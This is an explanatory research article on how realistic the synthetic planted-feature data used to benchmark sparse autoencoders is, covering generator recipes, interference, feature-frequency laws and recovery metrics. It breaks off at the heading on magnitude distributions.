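# How realistic are the synthetic feature distributions used to test dictionary learning?

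## How planted-feature tests work and what they assume

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers train SAEs on language models hoping that each direction will stand for one thing the model represents, such as the language of a text or the presence of a legal term. SAEs are one approach to dictionary learning, the older problem of finding a set of directions (the dictionary) so that a few of them are enough to build any given data vector. Nobody has a list of what a language model represents, so researchers can't check whether an SAE has found the right directions. They therefore also run SAEs on artificial data built from directions they chose, and count how many the SAE recovers. How far the results apply to language models depends on how closely the artificial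 data resemble the models' internal states.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 768 entries. The experimenter can collect activations at several points in a layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) lists the residual stream, which is the running sum that passes from layer to layer, and the outputs of the two kinds of sublayer that add to it.

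A single entry of an activation rarely means anything. The usual explanation combines two hypotheses, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out both at length. The linear representation hypothesis is that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A feature may be a complicated function of the text, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The superposition hypothesis is that a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has an enormous number of nearly perpendicular ones. Because these directions overlap slightly, a feature that fires also produces a faint false signal along the directions of others, which is called interference.

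Superposition is useful only if features are mostly off. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which a single number stores two on-off features as the first minus the second. A positive value means the first is on, a negative value means the second is on, and zero means neither is. This fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If each is on independently for 1% of samples, that happens in about one in ten thousand samples. But the readout has to treat positive and negative values separately, because a purely linear readout never captures more than half of either feature's variance, however rarely the features are on.

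### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE tries to undo this packing. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a value for each of its latents, the learned units that are supposed to correspond to features:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most latents to zero. In the simplest case $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then builds a reconstruction from the latents that remain:

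$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, the SAE's guess at a feature direction. Training adjusts all the weights to shrink a loss with two terms, the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on the latents' activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction the SAE gives up for sparsity. The SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a sample. The dictionaries are large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 32 latents per activation dimension, or 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

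This loss doesn't refer to the model's features. Researchers assume that directions which rebuild activations accurately and sparsely will be the ones the model uses. On a language model, they can test this only through proxies, such as whether a few latents suffice to classify texts by topic, or whether a second language model can describe what a latent responds to. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the proxies in SAEBench, the most widely used collection. Two of them measure what happens to simple classifiers after the experimenter switches off selected latents. With 500 latents switched off at a time, scores on both got worse the longer an SAE trained. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an SAE at random values, or held its directions close to their random starting points. These versions scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against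 0.90 on interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on classification with few latents. A good proxy score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

### The standard generator

Experimenters can avoid the problem by making data whose features they already know. A generator is a procedure for making such data, and a planted feature is one of the directions it uses, together with the rule for when that direction appears. The standard method has four steps.

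1. Fix $N$ feature directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$ in a space of $D$ dimensions, with $N$ larger than $D$. For each one, draw $D$ numbers from a normal distribution and rescale the resulting vector to length one, so that every orientation is equally likely.
2. For each new sample, toss a biased coin for every feature. The indicator $z_i$ is 1, and the feature fires, with firing probability $p_i$; otherwise $z_i$ is 0.
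3. For each feature that fires, draw a magnitude $c_i$.
4. Add up the results to get the artificial activation:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i \, c_i \, d_i$$

The SAE trains on many such samples without access to the directions, the coin tosses or the magnitudes. Afterwards the experimenter compares its learned dictionary with the planted one. The average number of features active on a sample, $K$, is the sum of the firing probabilities.

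This is the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, named after the coin toss and the bell curve, and it predates its use on language models. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, used it to prove that a classical method can find a planted dictionary, at least locally, when there are as many directions as dimensions. They needed the coin toss because a smooth distribution of strengths almost never gives an exact zero. They chose the Gaussian "mainly for simplicity reasons". In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used artificial sparse features for a different purpose, to show that superposition arises in training. They gave small networks the feature values and let them learn the directions. At the end of that year, the AI safety company Conjecture combined the two approaches. Its *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* planted random directions, trained an SAE on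 their sums and recovered the directions.

Later generators draw magnitudes differently. Gribonval and Schnass centre them on zero, so half are negative. The latents of a ReLU SAE cannot be negative, so most SAE researchers keep magnitudes positive. Korznikov and colleagues draw them from a log-normal distribution. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that combines frequency, correlation, hierarchy and superposition, uses a normal distribution with a positive mean, cut off at zero.

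Another variation replaces the coin tosses with a fixed count, so that exactly $K$ features fire on every sample. *Local identifiability of $l_1$-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) treats the two versions as separate models. With coin tosses, the number of firing features varies between samples. When 3,200 features each fire with probability 0.00625, as in one of Korznikov and colleagues' settings, 20 fire on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A fixed count removes this variation, which can favour an SAE that always keeps exactly $K$ latents, because its built-in rule then matches the data exactly. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), five planted features fire on each sample, and the SAE keeps five latents by default. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation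 Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, also fix the count, at three in their main experiments.

### How much features disturb each other

The recipe is simple enough to give the size of the interference by hand. Take one planted direction $d_i$ and measure how far a sample points along it:

$$d_i \cdot x = z_i c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j c_j \, (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first term is the signal. The rest is interference, and each active feature adds its magnitude times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For random directions that cosine is as often positive as negative, so the interference averages out to zero. Its typical size follows from the squared cosine. The squares of a unit vector's $D$ coordinates add up to one, and no coordinate has any advantage over the others, so each square is $1/D$ on average. The same holds for the squared cosine of two random directions. With about $K$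 other features active at magnitude $c$, the cross terms cancel on average and the variances add:

$$\text{typical interference} \approx \sqrt{K \cdot c^2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{D}} = c\,\sqrt{K/D}$$

If magnitudes vary, the mean of their squares takes the place of $c^2$.

For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 34 active features, 768 dimensions and magnitudes around 4.5. The interference is then $4.5 \times \sqrt{34/768}$, or about 0.95. A feature reads as 4.5 when it fires and 0 when it is silent, give or take 0.95 in both cases.

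Even with that gap, a simple detector makes many errors, because the generator has 16,384 planted features. Suppose the detector measures every sample along every planted direction and counts a feature as active when the reading passes 2.25, the halfway point. If the interference is roughly normal, a silent feature passes that threshold on about 0.9% of samples, which produces around 140 false alarms per sample against 34 true firings. Raising the threshold to about 3.6 cuts the false alarms to one per sample, but the detector then misses some 18% of the true firings. An SAE can do better because its encoder need not read along the same directions that its decoder writes; Shi and colleagues show how separate reading directions lower the error. The arithmetic still explains why recovery is hard even on data this clean. The total number of features, $N$, does not enter the interference formula,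 but a larger $N$ means more silent features that can set off false alarms.

The ratio $\sqrt{K/D}$, which is interference as a share of a typical magnitude, differs a good deal between generators in the literature.

| Generator | Planted features | Dimensions | Active per sample | $\sqrt{K/D}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, main setting | 16 | 8 | exactly 3 | 0.61 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 on average | 0.45 |
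| *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | 100 | 50 | exactly 5 | 0.32 |

The worked example has a ratio of 0.21, so the small generators have stronger interference, even though they look like the easy cases. It is unclear where a language model falls, because nobody can count its active features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, with L0 between 80 and 320. If those were the true numbers of active features, the ratio would lie between 0.19 and 0.37. The worked example and the generator with 100 planted features fall inside that range, and the other two lie above it. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the experimenters chose the L0 values and did not count the model's own features.

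### What the recipe takes for granted

In its plainest form the standard generator settles a number of open matters by decree:

- All features fire equally often. Elhage and colleagues allowed each feature its own sparsity on paper and in practice mostly gave them all the same one.
- Features fire independently, so "golden retriever" is no likelier to fire when "dog" does.
- One magnitude law covers every feature.
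- Directions are random. Related features lie no closer together than unrelated ones.
- Everything is sparse. There is no dense direction, meaning one that carries signal on a large share of tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* goes a small step beyond this by adding the same constant vector to every sample.
- There is no noise, so the planted features account for the whole of each sample.
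- Samples have no order. Each is a fresh draw, whereas the tokens of a text follow one another.

Underneath all of these lies the linear representation hypothesis, which is true of the artificial data by construction.

Researchers who use such generators mostly acknowledge these simplifications. Gribonval and Schnass conceded that their model might seem simplistic because it had no noise and no samples that combined a few large strengths with many small ones. O'Neill and colleagues list constant sparsity and uncorrelated features among the limits of their study. Not all generators were this simple, and Conjecture's already had correlated features and unequal frequencies in 2022.

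### Types of SAE and measures of recovery

Planted-feature tests mostly compare kinds of SAE, which differ in how they keep latents sparse.

- L1 SAEs use the penalty in the loss above, the sum of the latents' absolute values.
- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest latents on each sample and set the others to zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest latents across a whole batch of samples, so that $k$ is an average and single samples may use more or fewer.
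- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold and zero it below that.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary, each of which has to reconstruct the activation alone, and this pushes common, general features into the smallest portion.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation and subtracting its contribution.

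The L1 penalty tends to make SAEs understate magnitudes, which is one reason for the other designs. In an example from a commenter on Conjecture's report, a single latent should output 2, and the loss is its squared error plus the size of its output. That loss is lowest when the latent outputs 1.5.

Four measures recur in the results. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Maximum cosine similarity is the cosine between a planted feature's direction and that of the closest latent. Researchers report either its mean over all features or the share of features above a threshold, often 0.8. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with planted features one to one to maximize total similarity, then averages the absolute cosine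 over the pairs. Firing F1 treats a latent as a detector for its matching feature. It combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct and the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches into a single number between 0 and 1.

Of these, only explained variance can be measured on a real language model, and it is a poor substitute for the others. Conjecture found that an SAE with too small an L1 penalty could reconstruct planted data well and still miss the planted directions. Maximum cosine similarity can match several planted features to the same latent and does not detect redundant copies, as Conjecture acknowledged. MCC prevents the double matching by pairing features and latents one to one. O'Neill and colleagues, however, use the name MCC for two quantities, one computed from the directions and the other from the correlation between true and learned feature strengths.

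Random directions can also resemble planted features by chance, especially in low-dimensional spaces. Among 16 random directions in eight dimensions, the one closest to a given planted feature typically has a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest typically has a cosine of about 0.35. An average closest-match cosine of 0.6 would therefore be no better than chance in the smaller setting but well above chance in the larger one.

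### Three meanings of "realistic"

People who call a generator realistic may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

The most literal claim is that features in the generator fire as often, as strongly and in the same combinations as features in a language model, and that their directions are arranged the same way. Nobody has the measurements of real features needed to check this, so researchers use substitutes such as word frequencies or the latents of existing SAEs.

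A looser claim is that SAEs trained on the artificial data behave as they do on real activations, with similar reconstruction curves, similar numbers of latents that never fire, and similar failures. An early comparison by Conjecture found large differences. On a small language model, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, whereas oversized dictionaries on the planted data had many, and dictionaries of different sizes agreed with each other much less than on the planted data. The report listed many possible causes, including noise, feature directions that vary from sample to sample, too little superposition (the generator had only twice as many features as dimensions), too narrow a spread of feature frequencies, and SAEs that had not finished training. Its author later wrote that he strongly suspected incomplete training. A mismatch in behaviour therefore doesn't show which part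 of a generator is wrong, or even that the generator is at fault. Nor would similar behaviour prove that the generator is realistic, since quite different generators could produce the same curves. As Shi and colleagues rightly argue, a test on planted features establishes recovery for that generator, and applying the result to a trained network requires a separate check of how features behave there.

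Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that planted data obeying the linear representation hypothesis are the best case for an SAE, so a design that fails on them has little hope on a language model. If they are right, a test can be useful even when we don't know how realistic its generator is. The argument is reasonable as far as the hypothesis goes, but it also requires the generator to be easier than a language model in every other respect that matters, and the interference ratios above suggest that some generators may not be. An SAE that fails with 16 features in eight dimensions may be failing at something it would never have to do on a language model.

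When researchers use a planted-feature test to choose between SAE designs, they assume that the design that recovers more planted features is also better on real activations. A generator could have the wrong statistics and still rank the designs correctly, but the ranking on real activations is itself uncertain. When Chanin compared four SAEs that differed widely, the proxy measures gave moderately similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four variants of one Matryoshka design, the correlation was only 0.08. Researchers can therefore check a generator's rankings against real activations when the designs differ widely, but they have no dependable real ranking for the small design changes that most papers propose.

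## How often features fire: equal versus heavy-tailed frequencies

The simplest generators give every planted feature the same firing probability. Few people expect this to hold in a language model, where a feature for commas would fire in most sentences and one for a minor Danish poet perhaps once in millions of tokens. It is less clear how uneven the real frequencies are, and whether the unevenness would change the results of planted-feature tests.

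### Frequencies of latents in trained SAEs

Most estimates of real frequencies come from counting how often SAE latents fire, though the SAE's training may account for part of the unevenness. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B and recorded how often each latent fired on 100,000 new tokens. They ranked the latents from most to least frequent and plotted frequency against rank on logarithmic axes, where a power law (frequency proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{\alpha}$) is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. The fitted exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20. At an exponent of 1, the 1,000th-ranked latent fires a tenth as often as the 100th.

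The line fits the middle of the ranking best. The rarest latents fire less often than it predicts, and a shortage of test tokens doesn't explain the difference. If firing frequencies in the largest SAE, which has 256 active latents per token, followed a power law with exponent 1 across the whole ranking, the rarest latent would still fire several dozen times in 100,000 tokens.

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) found the same shape in openly released SAEs. A power law fitted almost perfectly between ranks 100 and 20,000 ($R^2 = 0.996$), and beyond that the latents again fired less often than it predicts. Ayonrinde attributes this shortfall to training, where a latent that fires rarely gets few updates, so it stays poorly tuned and fires even less.

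He also tried setting the frequencies directly. In his Feature Choice SAEs, each latent has a quota, the number of tokens per batch on which it must fire. Power-law quotas beat equal quotas by more than 10% on loss recovered, a measure of how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. This is better evidence than a fitted curve because it shows that forcing equal frequencies hurts performance. The evidence isn't clean, though, because he first trains the SAE without quotas and adds them in fine-tuning, so equal quotas may simply have disrupted latents that had already settled at unequal frequencies.

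The full range of firing frequencies is very wide. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, sorted the latents of a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open model, by how often they fired. The rarest fired about once in ten million tokens, and the most frequent fired on up to 59% of tokens. About 10,000 of the roughly 16,300 latents fired between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens.

### Zipf and log-uniform laws

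Designers of generators mostly use one of two laws to make frequencies uneven. The first is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Zipf, who found it in word counts:

$$p_i = \frac{C}{i^{\alpha}}$$

Here $i$ is the feature's rank and $C$ sets the average number of active features. The law must be flattened for the top-ranked features, because it can give them firing probabilities above 1. With exponent 1 and 65,000 latents, 256 of them active per token, the first-ranked latent would have to fire about 22 times on every token, when it can fire at most once. Ayonrinde therefore adds a constant to the rank. He finds a constant of about 6.8 for SAEs on activations of GPT-2's size, and cites 2.7 for English words. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead caps probabilities at 1.

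The second law is log-uniform. The designer picks a lowest probability $a$ and a highest probability $b$, then draws the logarithm of each $p_i$ uniformly between $\log a$ and $\log b$. Every tenfold band of probability holds the same number of features, whereas under Zipf's law with exponent 1, each tenfold band holds ten times as many features as the band above it.

This difference determines where the firings come from. Under Zipf's law with exponent 1, every band contributes the same number of firings, because ten times as many features each fire a tenth as often. Under the log-uniform law, the features with probabilities between some value $t$ and the maximum $b$ produce a share

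$$\frac{b - t}{b - a}$$

of all firings. With $a$ far below $b$, the top tenfold band alone produces about 90%. The next table works this out for 3,200 features, ignoring any cut at 1.

| Law | Most frequent relative to rarest | Firings from the most frequent 23% | Firings from the rarest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies | 1 | 23% | 50% |
| Zipf, exponent 0.5 | 57 | 47% | 30% |
| Zipf, exponent 1 | 3,200 | 83% | 8% |
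| Log-uniform, $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$ | 20,000 | 90% | 0.7% |

People call all the uneven frequency distributions heavy-tailed or long-tailed, because a few features fire often and many fire rarely. But the distributions differ in how much of the firing comes from rare features. An SAE that ignores the rarest half of the features misses nearly a third of the firings under one distribution and less than a hundredth under another.

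### The same generator with equal and unequal frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of equal and heavy-tailed frequencies. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with independent firing and log-normal magnitudes. In one version, every feature fired with probability 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities followed the log-uniform law in the last row of the table, which they chose to resemble the long-tailed frequencies of published SAEs. Both versions had about 20 active features per sample. They trained four kinds of SAE on each version, all with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

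With equal frequencies, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, although all three explained around 0.67 of the variance. With log-uniform frequencies, TopK's recovery fell to 43% and the other three rose to between 7% and 9%, with all four explaining about 0.71 of the variance. They recovered almost only the most frequent features, except that Matryoshka SAEs found a few more of middling frequency and missed some of the most frequent.

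Uneven frequencies hurt TopK, the best SAE, and helped the other three, but they mattered less than the choice of SAE. Changing the frequencies lowered TopK's score by 57 percentage points, while switching from TopK to BatchTopK at equal frequencies lowered the score by nearly 100. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leads because its strict limit on every sample leaves training less room to find other ways of rebuilding the data. TopK also has a built-in advantage when every sample has the same number of active features, but that doesn't explain its lead here, because this generator decides at random, separately for each feature, whether it fires.

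Recovery is hard in this setting even when all features fire equally often. O'Neill and colleagues estimate where recovery should be possible using a rule from compressed sensing, the theory of rebuilding sparse signals from few measurements. The rule requires the number of dimensions to be at least of the order of $K \ln(N/K)$, for $N$ features of which $K$ are active. Here that is $20 \times \ln(160)$, or about 101, against 100 dimensions. The rule holds only up to a constant factor, so 101 is not a sharp limit, but this experiment is close to it and other generators are not. The same calculation gives about 210 for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which has 768 dimensions. For Korznikov and colleagues' own SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, taking latents as a stand-in for features, it gives between about 550 and 1,740, against 2,304 dimensions.

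TopK's 99.9% shows that the data nevertheless contained enough information, so the other three SAEs failed because of their design or training. The rule may also explain why uneven frequencies helped them. In the log-uniform version, 736 features (23% of the total) produce 90% of the firings, or about 18 per sample. Identifying which 18 of the 736 fired requires only about $18 \times \ln(41)$, or 67, dimensions. The common features are therefore easier to recover than any feature in the equal version, although the rare ones add a little noise.

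Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAEs, and three did better on the version of the synthetic data whose feature frequencies the researchers call more realistic. For frequencies, this contradicts their argument that a more realistic setting would only be harder, since three of four SAEs fail even on such simple data. They made that argument with correlated features in mind, which their generator lacks.

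They also call TopK's lead an artefact of the simplified setup, because on Gemma-2-2B TopK SAEs, like the other types, scored nearly as well with frozen weights as with trained ones. This doesn't follow. If scores barely separate frozen SAEs from trained ones, we can't use them to tell whether TopK recovers more features than the other types in a real model. Song and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They trained several SAEs of each type on Pythia-160M from different random starts and measured how well the dictionaries agreed. TopK runs agreed best, with an MCC of about 0.80, and BatchTopK runs came second. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the directions are right, but BatchTopK would be unlikely to rank that high if it missed the real features as completely as it missed the planted ones.

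Korznikov and colleagues' rerun of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark makes training look even more important. They measured the average cosine between each planted feature and its closest latent. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own runs on the same generator, Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery of the types they trained, which did not include TopK. Both studies used the same frequencies, so Matryoshka's different ranking must come from differences in training or in the measure of recovery.

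### Why the loss favours frequent features

The squared reconstruction error explains why the common features come first. Suppose the planted directions are nearly perpendicular, and compare an SAE that represents feature $i$ perfectly with one that ignores it. Ignoring the feature costs $c_i^2$ on each sample where it fires and nothing on the others. The average cost is

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_i \approx p_i \, \mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$$

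In Korznikov and colleagues' generator, all features have the same magnitude distribution, so the variance lost by missing a feature depends only on its firing probability $p_i$. Missing the most frequent feature loses 20,000 times as much variance as missing the rarest. A feature's share of the variance is roughly its share of firings. An SAE could miss the rarest 1,600 features and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

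By the same reasoning, explained variance indicates little about how many features an SAE recovered. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. If the features those three recovered were the most frequent ones, they would carry between 50% and 59% of the variance, so latents that match no planted feature must have supplied the rest. The most frequent 43% of features produce nearly 99% of all firings, yet TopK explained only 71% of the variance, presumably because its encoder often misidentified which features were active.

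Representing a rare feature would still improve reconstruction slightly, and these SAEs had one latent for every planted feature. If they left the rare features out, the spare latents must have improved reconstruction more in some other way. Some may have represented two common features at once, so that when both fired, the SAE used one of its 20 active latents instead of two. Two features at the top of the range, each firing on 6.3% of samples, fire together on 0.4% of samples, while the median feature fires on 0.045%. By this count, roughly 125,000 pairs of features occur together more often than the median feature occurs, and the SAE has only 3,200 latents. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' remark about other ways of rebuilding the data, but they did not examine whether the unmatched latents were such pairs.

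An SAE also has few examples of rare features to learn from. The rarest feature in the log-uniform version fires about once in 316,000 samples. *Beyond SAEs* trains on a fixed pool of a million samples and passes over it five times, so such a feature would appear in about three samples, and the SAE would see the same three on every pass.

Better training can recover at least some of the rare features that SAEs miss, so the loss is not the only cause. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, divides them into five groups by frequency, and trains SAEs with as many latents as features. Two common remedies for latents that have stopped firing are resampling, which restarts them, and an auxiliary loss, which gives them something to learn. Both substantially improved recovery, including in the rare groups. The paper's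 own method, BeFOND, did better in all five groups. The size of each gain is uncertain because the breakdown by frequency comes from a single run and the methods compared had different target sparsities.

A stricter idea is that TopK SAEs recover a prefix, meaning all features down to some rank and none below it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tests this with Zipf-like exponents from 0.8 to 2.4, eight active features per sample and 512 dimensions. A feature counts as recovered only if a latent's direction has an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 with the planted direction. The stricter of the paper's two scores also requires the latent to detect the feature's firings with an F1 of at least 0.8. Interference in this generator is weak, with a ratio $\sqrt{K/D}$ of 0.125 against 0.45 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. This makes it better for isolating the effect of frequency,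 because interference is unlikely to explain why an SAE misses a rare feature.

### Experiments with Zipf frequencies

Song and colleagues begin with features that fire equally often. They plant 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active per sample, and train SAEs with 16 latents. TopK reached an MCC of 0.97 with the planted directions, and a standard L1 SAE reached 0.63. In eight dimensions, 0.63 is close to chance, so the standard SAE had learned very little. As in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the type of SAE made a very large difference even when all features were equally frequent. Part of this gap may arise because half of the magnitudes are negative, and a ReLU latent cannot output negative values.

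They then make the frequencies uneven in groups. The generator has 800 features in ten clusters of 80. Each sample first picks a cluster, with probabilities that follow Zipf's law, and then eight features from that cluster. The SAE is a TopK with only 80 latents, a tenth of what it would need, so it has to choose. After training, Song and colleagues match latents to features and count how many latents each cluster received. The count $D_i$ for cluster $i$ roughly follows

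$$D_i \propto p_i^{\beta}$$

with $\beta$ between 1.26 and 1.46 for Zipf exponents from 1.0 to 2.0. Because $\beta$ is above 1, common clusters get more than their share. At a Zipf exponent of 1.0 the top cluster supplies 34% of the samples. In proportion it would get 27 of the 80 latents, and the fitted formula gives it 36, while the last cluster gets one or two. At an exponent of 2.0 the top cluster gets about 61, and only the most frequent clusters show meaningful recovery.

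The direction of this result is believable, but the recovery scores need careful interpretation. In the 20 dimensions these experiments use, the SAEs scored an MCC of about 0.74 with equally likely clusters, but 80 random directions matched against 800 random features would score about 0.66. The compressed-sensing rule requires about 37 dimensions here, so the space was too small for good recovery at any frequency.

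A larger version has 400,000 features in 50,000 clusters. To imitate token counts in a sample of text, cluster frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1.05 down to rank 40,000 and 30 after that. Song and colleagues test whether two SAEs trained from different starting points learn the same direction. With 80 latents, frequency made little difference to how well the two runs agreed. With 1,000 and 10,000 latents, agreement was better for more frequent latents. They explain this by how many latents each cluster can get. A simpler explanation for much of the tail is that the training set has only 100,000 samples. Beyond about rank 10,000, a cluster appears less than once on average, and an SAE cannot learn features that are missing from its training data.

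The pattern carries over to a language model. On Pythia-160M, the rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners in another run. The average was already 0.74 for the second-rarest group, which fired up to 54 times per million, and it rose steadily with frequency to 0.96 for the 33 most frequent latents. This decline toward the tail is much gentler than the near-total loss of rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' generator, but the comparison covers only those hard, rare features that were still common enough for an SAE to learn a latent for them.

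O'Neill and colleagues tested whether Zipf frequencies change which method works best. They compared SAEs, encoders with an extra layer, and sparse coding, which searches for the best latents separately for each sample. They used the same small generator with 16 features but set a Zipf exponent of 1.0. The methods ranked in the same order, though sparse coding's lead shrank.

When O'Neill and colleagues gave the methods the true feature strengths to learn from, the best MCC rose from about 0.6 with equal frequencies to about 0.8 with Zipf frequencies. When they gave the methods the true directions, it rose from about 0.75 to 0.85. But when the methods had to learn both from the data, as they must when an SAE is trained on a language model, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 and training became less stable.

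Frequency may not be the only cause of this, because the generator also applies Zipf's law to magnitudes. The feature at rank 16 is therefore both rarer and weaker than the first, and by the loss formula it counts for only about 1/4,000 as much. If only frequency followed Zipf's law, it would count for 1/16 as much.

*Beyond SAEs* separates the two influences. It keeps the same log-normal magnitudes for every feature, shuffles which feature gets which rank, and varies only the exponent, across four values. The generator targets 60 active features, and for most SAE types the experimenters try 60, 90 and 120 active latents and report the best, so TopK isn't tied to a single guess at the sparsity. A language model has no planted features to use for choosing the best setting, so the reported scores are what each type could achieve with good tuning.

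### How rare the rarest features are

Generators with uneven frequencies still differ widely in the tail. The table compares three of them with the latents that Song and colleagues counted on Pythia-160M. The last row describes the generator from *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025), which has 1,024 features in 256 dimensions and only two frequency levels.

| Source of the frequencies | Most frequent | Rarest | Share firing less than 54 times per million |
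|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues | 59% | 1 in 10 million | 16% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, log-uniform version | 6.3% | 1 in 316,000 | 29% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 40% | 1 in 2,000 | none |
| *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* | 20% | 1 in 50 | none |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a Zipf exponent of 0.5, at most half the exponent Peter and Søgaard fitted to latents. Over 16,384 features, an exponent of 0.5 makes the most frequent feature fire 128 times as often as the least frequent, while an exponent of 1 makes it fire 16,384 times as often. The benchmark's highest and lowest stated frequencies, 0.4 and $5 \times 10^{-4}$, differ by a factor of 800, so its curve can't be a pure power law, but its tail is still far lighter than any in the SAE measurements. At least one in six Pythia latents fires less than a ninth as often as the benchmark's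 rarest feature.

A feature's firing frequency matters because it determines how many examples of the feature an SAE sees in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train on 200 million samples, in which their rarest feature fires about 100,000 times. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, in which a latent that fires 2.4 times per million would have fired 1,200 times. Good recovery on the benchmark is not evidence that an SAE could learn a feature from so few examples. The benchmark's designers also recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they say SAEs for language models are also always too narrow. An SAE that narrow can't learn most of the rare features, however their frequencies are distributed.

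Korznikov and colleagues' version has the opposite fault. It has more very rare features than the Pythia SAE, but none that fires on more than 6.3% of samples. It also spreads its features too evenly across frequencies. Only 31% of them fall between 54 and 1,200 firings per million, compared with 62% of the Pythia latents. An SAE's score on this generator therefore depends heavily on the rarest and most frequent features, and little on the mid-frequency features that make up most of a real SAE's dictionary. A distribution that peaks at middle frequencies would fit the measurements better than a log-uniform or Zipf distribution, though the measurements come from only one SAE on one small model.

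A test can vary the number of active features per sample and still have every feature fire equally often. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, makes this point about a test by Chen and colleagues with 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half the samples contained three features and half contained 20, but each feature fired on 9% of samples. The survey rightly concludes that such a test is not evidence about the long tail of language.

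Ignoring a rare feature can increase the loss more than ignoring a common one if the rare feature is strong enough. The generator in the table's last row varies strength as well as frequency. Its rare, strong features fire on 2% of samples with a typical magnitude of 1, and its common, weak features fire on 20% with a typical magnitude of 0.2. By the loss formula, ignoring a rare feature adds 0.02 to the loss, while ignoring a common one adds 0.008. An SAE that minimizes the loss should therefore learn the rare features first, even though they fire a tenth as often.

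## How strongly features fire: magnitude distributions

A feature's strength also varies from one firing to the next. A feature for French cities might respond strongly to "Marseille" and only faintly to "the port". A generator's magnitude distribution determines how large these differences are, and published generators use quite different distributions.

### Four magnitude laws

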